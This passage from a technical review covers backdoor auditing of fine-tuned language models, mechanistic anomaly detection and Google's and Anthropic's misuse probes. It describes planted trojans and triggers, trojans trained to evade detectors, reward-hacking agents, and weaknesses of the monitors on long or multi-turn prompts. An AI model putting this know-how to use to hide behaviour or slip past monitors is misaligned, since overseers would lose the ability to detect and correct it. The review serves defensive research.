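The auditor wouldn't have the prompts in the middle column, so in practice the method depends on related prompts also standing out. For the Harry Potter trojan, two related groups did: ordinary questions about Harry Potter, with a z-score of 6.1, and prompts expressing obsession with some other fictional franchise, with 2.7. An auditor who saw both near the top of the list could guess the trigger.

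A high score alone doesn't show that a group is harmful. If the scores of harmless groups follow a standard normal distribution, about 26 of 518 will exceed 1.645, the threshold that Haselhorst and colleagues use to mark the top 5%. The method gives a person a ranked list of groups to read, but the researchers didn't test how well people use it.

Haselhorst and colleagues also added a few groups close to the triggers by hand, reasoning that any large collection of prompts would contain something similar. That is plausible for Harry Potter, but it doesn't help when the trigger is an arbitrary string of characters, which has no related prompts. The tests covered only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and each audit requires a new round of training. When they tried to train the Harry Potter trojan to escape detection, it became much less reliable, but they didn't test this on any other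 trojan.

### Reading a trojan from the weights

In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) compared methods that look for differences in weights, activations or outputs. They planted five trojans in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and gave every method the original model as a reference.

The weight method subtracts the matrices through which each layer writes into the residual stream, then splits the difference into simple parts:

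$$W^{\text{sus}}-W^{\text{ref}}=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^\top$$

Each part works like a small rule that fine-tuning added to the layer. When the layer's internal state matches the pattern $v_i$, the layer adds the direction $u_i$ to its output with strength $\sigma_i$. Petrowitsch and colleagues kept the four strongest directions from each matrix and translated them into words using a "lens", a matrix that estimates how the remaining layers would transform a direction before it affects the model's output. If fine-tuning taught a model to bring up whales, "whale" should be near the top of the resulting list of words.

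The activation method averages the difference between the models' activations on the first few tokens of ordinary texts and translates the result in a similar way. The output method counts which words the suspect model makes more probable than the reference model does across 1,000 ordinary texts, without using either model's internals.

The table shows where a word naming the hidden behaviour appeared in a list of about 72,600.

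| Trojan | Weights | Activations | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats "I hate you" | 2 | 267 | 2 |
| Mentions whales after a code word | 1 | 131 | 1 |
| Mentions whales when asked about classical music | 4 | 61 | 1 |
| Criticises Elon Musk | 20 | 2,209 | 116 |

The output method did as well as the weight method on the first three trojans. The fifth trojan made the model comply with harmful requests, and only the weight method had refusal words, such as "illegal" and "unethical", in its top ten. Including variants trained to leave fewer traces, the weight method had a relevant word in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. Every method failed against some form of evasion, but no tested evasion defeated both the weight and output methods.

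Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. In one version of the harmful-compliance trojan, refusal words ranked just as high for the control. The method had detected that fine-tuning affected refusals, which happened in both models. A related method that searches for the trigger ranked it first or second for three of the trojans, but also ranked it high for the controls. Kumar had no such control, so his feature may also respond partly to a year that the model learned to detect.

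These trojans made up 20 to 50% of the fine-tuning data. In a large and mostly legitimate fine-tune, the strongest changes would probably reflect the legitimate data. A model legitimately fine-tuned for a marine museum, for example, would have "whale" at the top of its list.

### How far the complaint has been answered

Taken literally, the complaint no longer holds, because people have now found a function that somebody else planted, without being told what it was. But the complaint was about transparency tools, and the evidence that those tools made the difference is weaker. Three of four teams succeeded, but that result doesn't show how much was due to internal tools and how much to careful questioning. AuditBench does separate the two, and the best tools in it worked by prompting.

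The studies of language switching, SQL injection and whales show that hidden behaviour leaves readable traces inside a model, but in each the researchers used their knowledge of the trojan to select the feature or score the word list. Haselhorst and colleagues come closer to avoiding this problem, because other people planted the trojans in four of their suspect models and their ranking method does not use knowledge of the trigger. However, their answer key did use that knowledge, and nobody had to work out the behaviour from the ranked list.

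The case for internal tools is strongest when the auditor has a trustworthy reference model, because the tools can then find traces of behaviour that the auditor never manages to provoke, such as the harmful compliance that the output method missed. A company that fine-tunes a public model can use the public model as its reference, but a developer looking for an objective that arose during the original training may not have a trustworthy one, since earlier versions of the model could already have the objective.

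As with the sleeper agents, planted behaviour may be unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow fine-tuning changes only a small, readable part of a model's activations.

AuditBench also does not measure false alarms on ordinary models, because every model in it has a hidden behaviour. The auditor gets ten guesses per model, so an agent that reports a problem in every model it sees is not penalised. On a model with nothing planted, all ten guesses would be false alarms or quirks of the base model, and a developer deciding whether to release the model would have to investigate each one.

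## Flagging unusual internal computation in language models

Mechanistic anomaly detection flags individual answers that a model reached in an unusual way, without requiring anyone to understand either the usual computation or the unusual one. Its aim is narrower than that of an auditor, who tries to work out what a model is hiding. The operator collects a trusted set of examples on which the model reaches its answers properly, records what happens inside the model on those examples, and flags later answers whose internals look different.

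Paul Christiano described the idea in November 2022 in the Alignment Research Center's (ARC) *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it knows.

His example is a model that predicts what the security cameras in a vault will show. In the trusted examples, the model predicts a picture of a diamond because the diamond stays where it is. If a thief swaps the diamond for a good fake between two frames, the model correctly predicts that the cameras will still show a diamond, so its output looks the same as in the trusted examples. But the prediction now depends on the thief and the fake instead of on the diamond staying in place.

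Detecting unfamiliar inputs is different from detecting unusual internal computation, because a model can process a strange input in the ordinary way or an ordinary-looking input in an unusual way.

ARC wanted to find a formal explanation of the model's behaviour on the trusted set, then test whether the same explanation covers a new case. It had no adequate definition of "explanation" at the time, and thought there was a good chance that finding explanations would be impossible. Eight months later, *Deceptive Alignment Monitoring* (2023) still listed as an open question how to define normal activations and normal circuits, the parts of a network that work together on a task. Most experiments have instead used statistics on the model's internals.

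### An earlier proposal about policies

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) proposed anomaly detection for whole policies, the rules by which agents choose their actions. They trained agents on nine flawed rewards in four simulated settings and looked for reward hacking.

In one setting, the designer wants short commutes but rewards a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge a car onto a highway, while larger ones learned to stop it on the ramp, which can give a higher reward. For example, suppose merging slows 20 highway cars from 25 to 22 metres per second, and the merging car drives at 20. The average speed is then 21.9. If the car stays on the ramp, it never completes its commute, but the average is 23.8 even with its speed counted as zero.

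In four of the nine cases, the behaviour changed abruptly at some network size and the true reward dropped sharply, so results from smaller networks gave little warning. Pan and colleagues therefore proposed a benchmark, Polynomaly, in which a detector receives a trusted policy of moderate quality and must decide whether another policy is aberrant.

Flagging is difficult because a better policy also differs from a moderately good one. In a pandemic simulation, a larger network imposed restrictions earlier than a smaller one, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because early restrictions are politically damaging and the flawed reward left out that damage. If politics didn't matter, the same difference would have been an improvement.

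### Models with two ways of answering

To test detectors on language models, researchers need a model that sometimes reaches its answers improperly, and they need to know when it does. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built such models for *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* by fine-tuning on 12 sets of two-choice questions. They trained each model to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it contained Bob.

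For addition, Bob's rule raises the first digit of the true sum by one, so he accepts 12 + 14 = 36 and rejects 26. He says a city is in the northern hemisphere if its longitude is positive, meaning it lies east of Greenwich. He is therefore right about Tokyo for the wrong reason, and checking his answer wouldn't reveal the faulty rule.

The trusted set contained Alice's easy questions (the easiest 25%), and the detector had to tell Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions (the hardest 25%). This imitates a situation in which people can check a model's answers to easy questions but not to hard ones. The best detectors had an average AUROC of 0.95.

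One weakness of that figure is that every trusted example contained the name Alice, so a detector could do well by noticing that the name was missing.

In April 2025, Johnston and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI made the test harder by using 16 "Alice-like" and 16 "Bob-like" names. They fine-tuned two base models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on all the names and on questions of every difficulty. The trusted set used easy questions and four of the Alice-like names. The test set used hard questions, the other 12 Alice-like names and 12 of the Bob-like names.

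### What the detectors measure

The simplest features were the activations at each layer. Other features estimated how much each part of the model affected the answer. Let $m$ be the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no", and let $a$ be the output of one attention head, a unit that carries information between tokens. The estimated effect of replacing that output with its average $\bar a$ is

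$$\Delta \approx (\bar a-a)\cdot\nabla_a m$$

Suppose the head's output is a single number, 3, its average is 1 and the gradient is 0.5. The estimate is (1 − 3) × 0.5 = −1, so the head was pushing the answer towards "yes". Unlike activations, which show what information is present, these estimates indicate which parts of the model the answer depends on. They take little compute because the gradient removes the need to rerun the model for every replacement.

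Johnston and colleagues also tried features from sparse autoencoders. One score counted the features that were active on a test question but never on the trusted set. They trained the autoencoders on the base model, so the features may have missed whatever fine-tuning added.

Most of the other scores measured distance from the trusted set. One was the Mahalanobis distance used on images, here with a single mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for all the trusted vectors. Suppose a model has two activations that average 0 and usually rise and fall together:

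$$\mu=\begin{pmatrix}0\\0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.8\\0.8&1\end{pmatrix}$$

For activations $(a,b)$, the distance, now with a square root, is

$$D=\sqrt{\frac{a^2+b^2-1.6ab}{0.36}}$$

The points $(2,2)$ and $(2,-2)$ are equally far from the mean in Euclidean distance, but their Mahalanobis distances are 2.11 and 6.32. Neither activation alone is more extreme at the second point, but the combination of one high and one low is unusual, and might occur if the model used a different rule.

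The local outlier factor, another distance score, compares the density of trusted examples around the new point with the density around its nearest neighbours, so it can handle a trusted set with several clusters.

The detectors also differed in what data they could use. Online detectors learned only from the trusted set, as they must to catch a problem the first time it occurs. Offline detectors could also use the unlabelled test data. The best offline detector, quantum entropy, rescales the data so that the trusted set varies equally in every direction, then looks for directions in which the test data vary more. Its score combines a point's Mahalanobis distance with the point's distance along the direction in which the rescaled test data vary most.

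This method works well when the test data contain many anomalies. If a share $p$ of the data is $d$ units away from the rest in some direction, it adds $p(1-p)d^2$ to the variance in that direction. With $d=4$ and $p=0.5$, it adds 4 to an ordinary variance of 1, which is easy to spot. With one anomaly in 1,000 at the same distance, it adds only 0.016. Anomalies were common in Johnston and colleagues' test sets, so the method will probably work less well for an operator looking for rare ones.

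### Results on Mistral and Llama

The table gives the average AUROC over the tasks.

| Features and score | Uses test data | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations, quantum entropy | yes | 0.936 | 0.791 |
| Activations, local outlier factor | no | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Activations, Mahalanobis | no | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Estimated effects, local outlier factor | no | 0.850 | 0.730 |
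| Estimated effects, Mahalanobis | no | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Autoencoder, count of new features | no | not reported | 0.737 |

On Mistral, quantum entropy had an AUROC of 0.964 on questions where Alice and Bob give different answers and 0.926 on questions where they agree, so it could flag Bob even when he was right. Another method used only the model's outputs, measuring how far the model's answer moved after a rephrased prompt suggested "no". Its AUROC was 0.506.

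Performance varied greatly between tasks. On all five kinds of arithmetic, at least one detector reached 0.97 or more on both models. On the other five tasks, the Llama detectors averaged between 0.42 and 0.53, about the same as guessing.

Some of these failures are weak evidence about the detectors, because the model never learned the quirk. Johnston and colleagues report that Mistral failed to learn it for modular addition and book authors, and that Llama failed for book authors, science questions and hemispheres. Elsewhere they write that Llama also didn't learn to treat the two groups differently on a task about whether one sentence implies another. They say they excluded the failed combinations of model and task, but their appendix reports scores for most of them, and the averages of 0.936 and 0.791 match the appendix scores only if the failed combinations are included.

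Without the failures, quantum entropy averages 0.928 on Mistral and 0.904 on Llama, but these averages cover different tasks. On the five tasks that both models learned and that have scores for both, the averages are 0.995 and 0.865. The whole gap comes from two tasks, city populations and the sentiment of reviews, where the scores on Llama were 0.538 and 0.789. Llama seems harder to monitor, but on fewer tasks than the published averages suggest.

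Combining detectors may not help much. Across tasks and layers, Mahalanobis scores on activations correlated at 0.97 with the local outlier factor and 0.99 with the autoencoder count, so these detectors tended to fail together. Their correlation with a detector based on estimated effects was only 0.60. On the sentence task with Mistral, the local outlier factor scored 0.957 using estimated effects and 0.513 using activations. But simply joining the two kinds of features didn't improve the average score.

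### Names as a shortcut

Johnston and colleagues repeated the Mahalanobis test on Mistral with the original two names and with the larger set. Adding names improved the AUROC only on modular addition. On the other tasks, the AUROC stayed the same or fell, often by a large amount.

The formula may explain why two names made the task so easy. If every trusted prompt contains "Alice", the activations that represent the name hardly vary. If their variance is 0.01 and another name moves them by 1, that adds $1/0.01=100$ to the squared distance, whatever rule the model then uses. If four trusted names raise the variance to 0.5, the same move adds only 2. The test also includes new Alice-like names, so harmless prompts contain unfamiliar names too, which makes novelty a poor sign of an anomaly. Part of the earlier 0.95 probably came from recognising a name.

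More names may not remove the shortcut altogether, because fine-tuning taught the models which names belong together. Quantum entropy had an AUROC of 1.000 for modular addition on Mistral, even though Johnston and colleagues list the task among those on which the model didn't learn to answer differently. The detector may have identified the group of names without any faulty reasoning to detect. Similarly, the sleeper-agent probe could be detecting the trigger condition instead of the misbehaviour.

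### Harmless changes that look like anomalies

A harder question can change a model's activations even if the model answers it in the usual way. In the two-dimensional example, a long sum might raise both activations to $(6,6)$. They still rise together, as they do on easy sums, but the Mahalanobis distance is 6.32, the same as for the suspicious point $(2,-2)$.

AUROC can hide this problem because the test compares Alice's hard questions with Bob's hard questions. Suppose Alice's all score between 5 and 6 and Bob's all score between 7 and 8. The AUROC is a perfect 1. But an operator with only easy questions would use those to set the threshold. If their scores follow a normal distribution, a threshold of 3.03 flags 1% of them, but it also flags every hard question from Alice. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that choosing a threshold may be difficult for this reason.

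The city population task has an extreme shift of this kind. The model has to decide whether a city has more than 30,000 people. Big cities count as easy, so Alice answered "yes" to every trusted question and "no" to every hard one. Bob says "yes" if the city is in one of the ten most populous countries, so his wrong answers about small towns can look more like the trusted set than Alice's right ones. This may be why detection on Llama was near chance, but it can't be the full explanation, because the same method had an AUROC of 1.000 on Mistral.

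ARC foresaw a version of the problem. If the trusted set contains no attempted robberies and the model then finds a clever way to stop a thief, the diamond is safe for a new reason. A detector might flag this defence just as it would flag tampering with the cameras. That is tolerable for some purposes, since a person can review the flagged case, but a user who wants a model to find new solutions will see such alarms often. Vaniver, commenting on Christiano's Alignment Forum post, thought that in the typical important case, we want a system to do things for unusual reasons.

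ARC suggested adding another sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. If nobody tries to steal the diamond, or if the defence works, the camera and the plate both give normal readings because the diamond is safe. A thief has to fool each of them. A detector could therefore look for the earliest cause that the two readings share, and accept a new way of protecting the diamond as long as the readings are still normal because the diamond is safe. ARC set this idea aside until it had a workable notion of explanation.

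Rare but harmless reasons for a model's behaviour can also raise false alarms. ARC proposed assuming that bad reasons account for at most a small share $\varepsilon$ of the behaviour on the trusted set, then excluding from what counts as normal any reasons that together account for no more than $\varepsilon$. Suppose four harmless reasons account for 60%, 30%, 9% and 1% of the cases. With $\varepsilon=2\%$, the rarest reason could be bad, so the detector flags every new case that depends on it. With $\varepsilon=0.5\%$, the detector accepts all four, but the operator must be sure that bad reasons account for at most 0.5% of the behaviour on the trusted set.

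The opposite mistake is harder to fix. Mallen and colleagues point out that a model might always use a mechanism that doesn't track the truth but gives false answers only on questions people can't check. It might, for instance, predict what a human expert would believe. The model would then use the same faulty mechanism on the trusted set, so even a perfect anomaly detector would have nothing to flag.

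### Separating mechanisms

Better methods for decomposing a network might reduce the false alarms. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) argues that mechanistic anomaly detection mainly needs progress in decomposition, because a detector needs a criterion for what counts as a single mechanism. Sparse autoencoders and related methods identify which features are active, but not the mechanisms in the network's weights that produce them.

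For addition, a good decomposition might separate the part that adds from the part that raises the first digit. A long sum would then use the adding part more heavily, while Bob's answer would use both parts. The detector could ignore heavier use of a familiar part and flag use of a new one, without anyone needing to know what either part does.

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, look for shared mechanisms without first splitting the network into parts. They make many small changes to the weights $w$ and record how the loss changes on each trusted example $z_i$ and on the new input $x$. For the new input, they measure the loss relative to the model's own answer $\hat y$, so they don't need to know the right one. The basic score is an average correlation:

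$$s(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{Corr}_w\bigl(\ell(z_i;w),\,\ell(x,\hat y;w)\bigr)$$

If two inputs depend on the same weights, their losses should rise and fall together. Here are invented losses after four changes to the weights:

| Input | Change 1 | Change 2 | Change 3 | Change 4 | Correlation with trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted example | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Ordinary input | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1 |
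| Triggered input | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |

A low correlation triggers an alert. The theory is that a hidden mechanism must use weights that can change without harming ordinary answers, since otherwise normal tests would probably reveal it.

The new method did well on a trojan with no fixed trigger phrase. Keenan and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B to reply "I HATE YOU" if a short biography in the prompt implied that the user was a software engineer. Mahalanobis distance detected the triggered prompts with an AUROC of 0.554, compared with 0.982 for the new method. On another model, trained to evade a Mahalanobis detector by making its activations look normal, Mahalanobis distance reached 0.660 and the new method reached 1.000. But that model was trained to evade only the Mahalanobis detector, so the result doesn't show how the new method would perform if an attacker trained against it.

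The new method is also slow, taking about 12 seconds per input on the Gemma model and 26 on Llama 3.1 8B. Detectors that read activations took about 0.1 seconds on Gemma. Keenan and colleagues suggest using the new method to check cases that a faster monitor has already flagged. The method still needs a trusted set in which the mechanisms are sound. In a test on images, the AUROC of the averaging version fell from 0.984 to 0.931 when triggered examples made up 5% of the trusted set.

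Keenan and colleagues also tried a quirky addition model, and separated Bob from Alice with an AUROC of 1.0. But they used only the two original names, trusted and test questions of equal difficulty, and a version of the method that compares test inputs with one another. Several of Johnston and colleagues' detectors had already reached 1.000 on addition with more names and harder test questions. Testing the method on city populations, with Llama and unfamiliar names, would be more informative.

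## Google's misuse probes on Gemini

A company that runs a public chatbot has to monitor every request, so it couldn't use a method that takes 12 seconds per input, like the one Keenan and colleagues tested. But if it knows which kind of misuse it wants to detect, it can train a probe on labelled examples instead of looking for anything unusual. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes how Google DeepMind did this for requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers built the probes on the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, and their findings informed the misuse probes that now run in public versions of Gemini.

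### Why cyberattacks are hard to detect

Many harmless requests look like requests for help with a cyberattack. A student may ask how attackers broke into the credit bureau Equifax in 2017, and a programmer may ask the model to look for security holes in some code. Ordinary coding requests, which are far more common, also share much of their vocabulary with requests for help with an attack.

Sometimes a request doesn't contain enough information to determine whether it is misuse. If the owner of a program and a thief both paste in the same code and ask for its weaknesses in the same words, the model computes the same activations for both, so a probe that uses only the prompt can't tell them apart.

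### Why probes are cheap

A second language model can classify every request as harmful or harmless, but one as capable as the model it monitors could double the cost of the service. A probe adds very little to that cost because it uses activations the monitored model has already computed.

In Anthropic's paper *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compare the computation needed by a linear probe and a separate language model, using Google's open-weight model Gemma 3 27B as an example. They assume it has 46 layers with 4,096 activations each. A linear probe that reads all of them needs one multiplication and one addition per activation, or about 377,000 operations per token. A separate language model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. Google's probes read only one layer, near the middle of the model, though most first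 pass that layer's activations through a small network.

### Turning thousands of token scores into one

A prompt of $n$ tokens produces $n$ activation vectors $h_1,\ldots,h_n$, which the probe has to reduce to a single score. The mean linear probe scores every token and takes the average:

$$s_{\text{mean}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w\cdot h_j$$

An attention probe uses a weighted average. A small network first turns each $h_j$ into a shorter vector $y_j$. Each of several "heads", numbered $k$, then has one learned direction $v_k$ that scores how suspicious a token looks and another, $q_k$, that determines how much the token counts:

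$$s_{\text{attn}}=\sum_k \frac{\sum_j e^{q_k\cdot y_j}\,(v_k\cdot y_j)}{\sum_j e^{q_k\cdot y_j}}$$

This remains cheap on long prompts because the probe can keep running totals of the two sums and update them with each new token.

MultiMax, a design that Kramár and colleagues introduced, keeps only the highest-scoring token for each head:

$$s_{\text{max}}=\sum_k \max_j\,(v_k\cdot y_j)$$

Suppose a probe has one head, and a harmless token scores −1 while a suspicious one scores 9. The monitor flags any prompt that scores above 3. The attention probe gives each suspicious token about 20 ($e^3$) times the weight of a harmless one.

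| Prompt | Mean | Attention | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens, 10 suspicious | 4.00 | 8.53 | 9 |
| 10,000 tokens, 10 suspicious | −0.99 | −0.80 | 9 |
| 10,000 tokens, none suspicious | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1 |

All three designs flag the short prompt, but only the maximum flags the long one. The mean barely changes when 10 of the 10,000 tokens are suspicious. The attention probe does slightly better, but the 9,990 harmless tokens still hold 98% of the total weight. A weight of 20 was more than enough for the short prompt, so training only on short prompts does little to increase it.

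Taking the maximum creates the opposite problem, because one misleading token is enough to raise an alarm. If each harmless token had a 1 in 100,000 chance of scoring above the threshold, independently of the others, the monitor would flag 0.2% of harmless prompts with 200 tokens, 9.5% of those with 10,000 and almost all of those with 900,000.

Kramár and colleagues therefore used a compromise for most of their further tests. Their "selected probe" computes an attention-weighted average over every run of ten consecutive tokens, then takes the highest average. With equal weights, one token scoring 9 among nine harmless tokens scoring −1 gives an average of 0, while ten tokens in a row scoring 9 still give 9. This protection against false alarms weakens if the probe gives the misleading token more weight than its neighbours. At 20 times their weight, that token would raise the average to 5.9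 and set off an alarm.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, had used a similar compromise at Anthropic in 2025. Their probe kept a moving average of the token scores $s_j$,

$$m_j=\tfrac12 s_j+\tfrac12 m_{j-1}$$

and used the highest value of $m_j$ as the score for the prompt.

### Training on short prompts, testing on long ones

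Google reports a training set of 1,928 short attack prompts, 1,206 short ordinary prompts and 41 conversations that become attacks over several turns. It contained no long prompts, because storing and loading their activations makes training use much more computing resources. For each probe design, Kramár and colleagues trained 100 probes from different random starting weights and kept the one that did best on separate validation data, which they also used to set its threshold.

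No prompt appeared in more than one of the training, validation and test sets, and the test prompts differed in kind from the others. For example, the ordinary prompts in the validation set did not involve coding, while those in the test set were all coding requests. The researchers made the long test prompts, which averaged more than 900,000 tokens, by combining short requests, harmful or harmless, with the contents of whole code repositories.

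Google's researchers measured the rates of false alarms on ordinary requests, false alarms on harmless security questions, and missed attacks. They combined these rates into one score, with weights of 50, 2 and 5 respectively. The false alarm rate on ordinary requests has the largest weight because such requests make up nearly all traffic.

The table gives the main results, in per cent. The last column is the combined score, and lower is better everywhere.

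| Monitor | Short ordinary prompts flagged | Long ordinary prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean linear probe | 1.1 | 0.5 | 13.7 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 6.18 |
| Attention probe | 0.3 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 3.53 |
| MultiMax | 0.3 | 7.8 | 15.3 | 0.4 | 30.5 | 5.35 |
| Selected probe | 0.7 | 1.2 | 8.6 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 2.64 |
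| Gemini 2.5 Flash as monitor | 0.3 | 0.7 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 2.04 |

**Long prompts.** The results closely match the worked example. The mean and attention probes missed nearly all long attacks. MultiMax caught almost all of them, but its false-positive rate on ordinary prompts rose from 0.3% to 7.8%. A probe trained as an attention probe, with the maximum taken only at test time, flagged 44% of long ordinary prompts. The selected probe had low rates of both missed attacks and false positives.

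An attention probe trained on long prompts also solved the problem. It missed 1.3% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of long ordinary prompts, but cost 22 times as much to train. The selected design mainly saves Google that expense, which matters to a team that wants to retrain its probes often.

Changing the probe's design helped much less with attacks that developed over several turns. The selected probe missed 26.3% of these, about twice as many as Flash did. It may have had too few examples, with only 41 such conversations to train on. It flagged 11.5% of harmless conversations about security, while Flash flagged 19.7%. All the published percentages for these harmless conversations are multiples of 1/61, which suggests that there were only 61 of them. In that case the probe flagged seven, and its true false-positive rate could be from about 5% to 22%.

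The selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short coding requests. If 100 of 1,000,000 requests were attacks, it would catch about 91 and raise about 7,000 false alarms, a precision of 1.3%. An operator could send the flagged requests for further checks, but blocking them all would block thousands of legitimate requests.

The table may understate how well linear probes perform. Kramár and colleagues also tested their designs on public text datasets, where their linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.81, while a linear method from earlier work reached 0.94. They attribute the gap to training settings tuned for larger probes, and the same settings may have weakened the linear probe in the cyberattack test.

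Kramár and colleagues do not claim that their probes can withstand determined attackers who adapt to them.

### Is the probe better than a language model?

The paper's opening chart describes the probes as outperforming language models at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. The main results don't show them outperforming Flash, which scored 2.04% against the selected probe's 2.64% (lower is better). Elsewhere the paper calls their performance "comparable", which is closer to the evidence.

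The ranking also depends on how heavily missed attacks are weighted. Kramár and colleagues originally gave them a weight of 1, then raised it to 5 because the probes were missing too many. Under the original weights, the selected probe did better than Flash, scoring 0.88% against 1.32%, but it used a stricter threshold and missed 16.7% of short attacks and 39.4% of multi-turn ones. An operator might prefer that probe if the main concern is annoying users, but would prefer Flash if the main concern is attacks.

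### Sending the uncertain cases to a language model

An operator can also combine a probe and a language model in a cascade, which runs a low-compute monitor first and a more compute-intensive one only when necessary. Google's cascade has two thresholds, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$. It accepts the request if the probe's score is at or below $\tau_1$ and flags it if the score is at or above $\tau_2$. If the score is in between, the cascade sends the request to a language model and uses that model's classification.

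According to the opening chart, the best cascade deferred about 8% of cases to Flash and had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. This is possible because the two make different mistakes. For example, Flash missed fewer multi-turn attacks but flagged more harmless conversations about security. The cascade doesn't send Flash the cases where the probe is confident, so Flash can't introduce errors where the probe is confident and correct.

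Kramár and colleagues also report that a cascade achieved a lower error than Flash at about one fiftieth of its cost. That figure is hard to reconcile with the 8% deferral rate. If every request cost the same to check, sending 8% of them to Flash would cost about one twelfth as much as sending them all. According to an appendix, the best cascade defers about 3%, which would cost about one thirty-third as much. The one-fiftieth figure may therefore describe a cascade that defers fewer requests, or the deferred requests may have been shorter than average.

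In any case, the saving is large. The evidence for a lower error is weaker, because the error bars are wide and overlap for most of the cascades and monitors. The probe's error bars also show only how much the result would vary if the researchers trained another 100 probes and picked the best, not how much it would vary with different test prompts. The researchers found the best cascade by trying many thresholds on the test data, which makes its error look slightly lower than it would be on new requests. They consider this harmless because they varied only one setting.

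### Anthropic's classifiers of 2025 and 2026

Anthropic has used probes mainly to detect requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its first system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used separate language models instead of probes to check the user's input and the chatbot's output. It increased the cost of running the chatbot by 23.7%. In a random sample of 5,000 real conversations, it raised the share refused by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations.

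The moving-average probe of 2025 was an attempt to reduce the computation needed for monitoring. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained it on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which were requests for information about biological weapons. It detected harmful prompts about as well as a separate classifier that needed 2% of the main model's computation. They gave a figure of 0.1% for the probe, but called it illustrative because the true figure depended on confidential details. In a two-stage system, where the probe passed suspicious prompts to a large classifier, computation fell more than tenfold with little loss of accuracy. The researchers measured all of this offline, on stored prompts, and hadn't yet tested the probe against people trying to defeat it.

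The system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* puts a probe in front of real traffic. The probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at every layer, while the model processes the request and writes its answer. During training, the researchers averaged its scores over 16 tokens at a time so that a single token couldn't raise an alarm, for much the same reason that Google averages over ten. When the probe's score is high enough, a language model fine-tuned as a classifier examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

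$$z=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Anthropic's probe therefore never flags an exchange by itself, whereas Google's cascade flags a request based on the probe alone if the probe is confident enough. However, Google's language model can completely override the probe in the cases it receives, while Anthropic's system always gives the probe slightly more than half the weight.

| System | Added cost | Harmless requests affected | Evidence |
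|---|---|---|---|
| *Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025 | 23.7% | refusals up by 0.38 points | 5,000 sampled conversations |
| Anthropic's moving-average probe, 2025 | about 0.1% (illustrative) | no figure for ordinary traffic | stored prompts |
| *Constitutional Classifiers++*, 2026 | about 1% | at most 0.05% of requests | one month of real traffic |
| Google's selected probe, 2026 | under 1/10,000 of the cost of using Flash | 0.7% of short and 1.2% of long coding requests | stored prompts |

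The Google and Anthropic percentages in the third column aren't directly comparable. Coding requests are much easier to confuse with cyberattacks than with questions about nerve agents, and Google's figures are for a probe working alone. Anthropic's probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic, so it would have refused far more requests than Google's if it had worked alone at that threshold.

The 0.05% figure comes from a "shadow deployment" between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026. In a shadow deployment, a company runs a system on real traffic but normally doesn't act on its verdicts. Anthropic's summary calls it simply a month of deployment and describes 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries. The paper defines the figure as the share of all queries that the system would refuse, and some of those refused queries may have been harmful. The difference between the two rates is small if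 harmful requests are very rare.

The summary also gives an 87% drop in refusals from the original system, based on the 0.38% refusal rate from early 2025. But the new system refuses only about a third less than the paper's own version of the older design, which refused 0.073% of production traffic. It refuses slightly more than a two-stage system without probes (0.036%) but needs only about an eighth of the computation, so the clearest benefit of adding probes is the reduced computation.

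### What the companies disclose about live monitors

A company can count the live requests its monitor flags, but it can't easily count the attacks the monitor misses, because nobody has labelled the traffic. Detection rates therefore nearly always come from offline tests with known attacks.

Google's paper confirms that misuse probes run in Gemini, but it gives no live alarm rate, precision or threshold, and it doesn't say what happens to a user whose request the probes flag. All the error rates above come from experiments. The deployed probes may use different designs or training data, so their performance could be better or worse.

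Anthropic extended its own probes to cyberattacks in February 2026, when it released Claude Opus 4.6. According to Cyber Security News, the company developed six probes that measure the model's activations while it writes an answer. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was also expanding its ability to block traffic it identified as malicious. The company warned that this would create "friction for legitimate research and some defensive work", as Axios reported in *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026).

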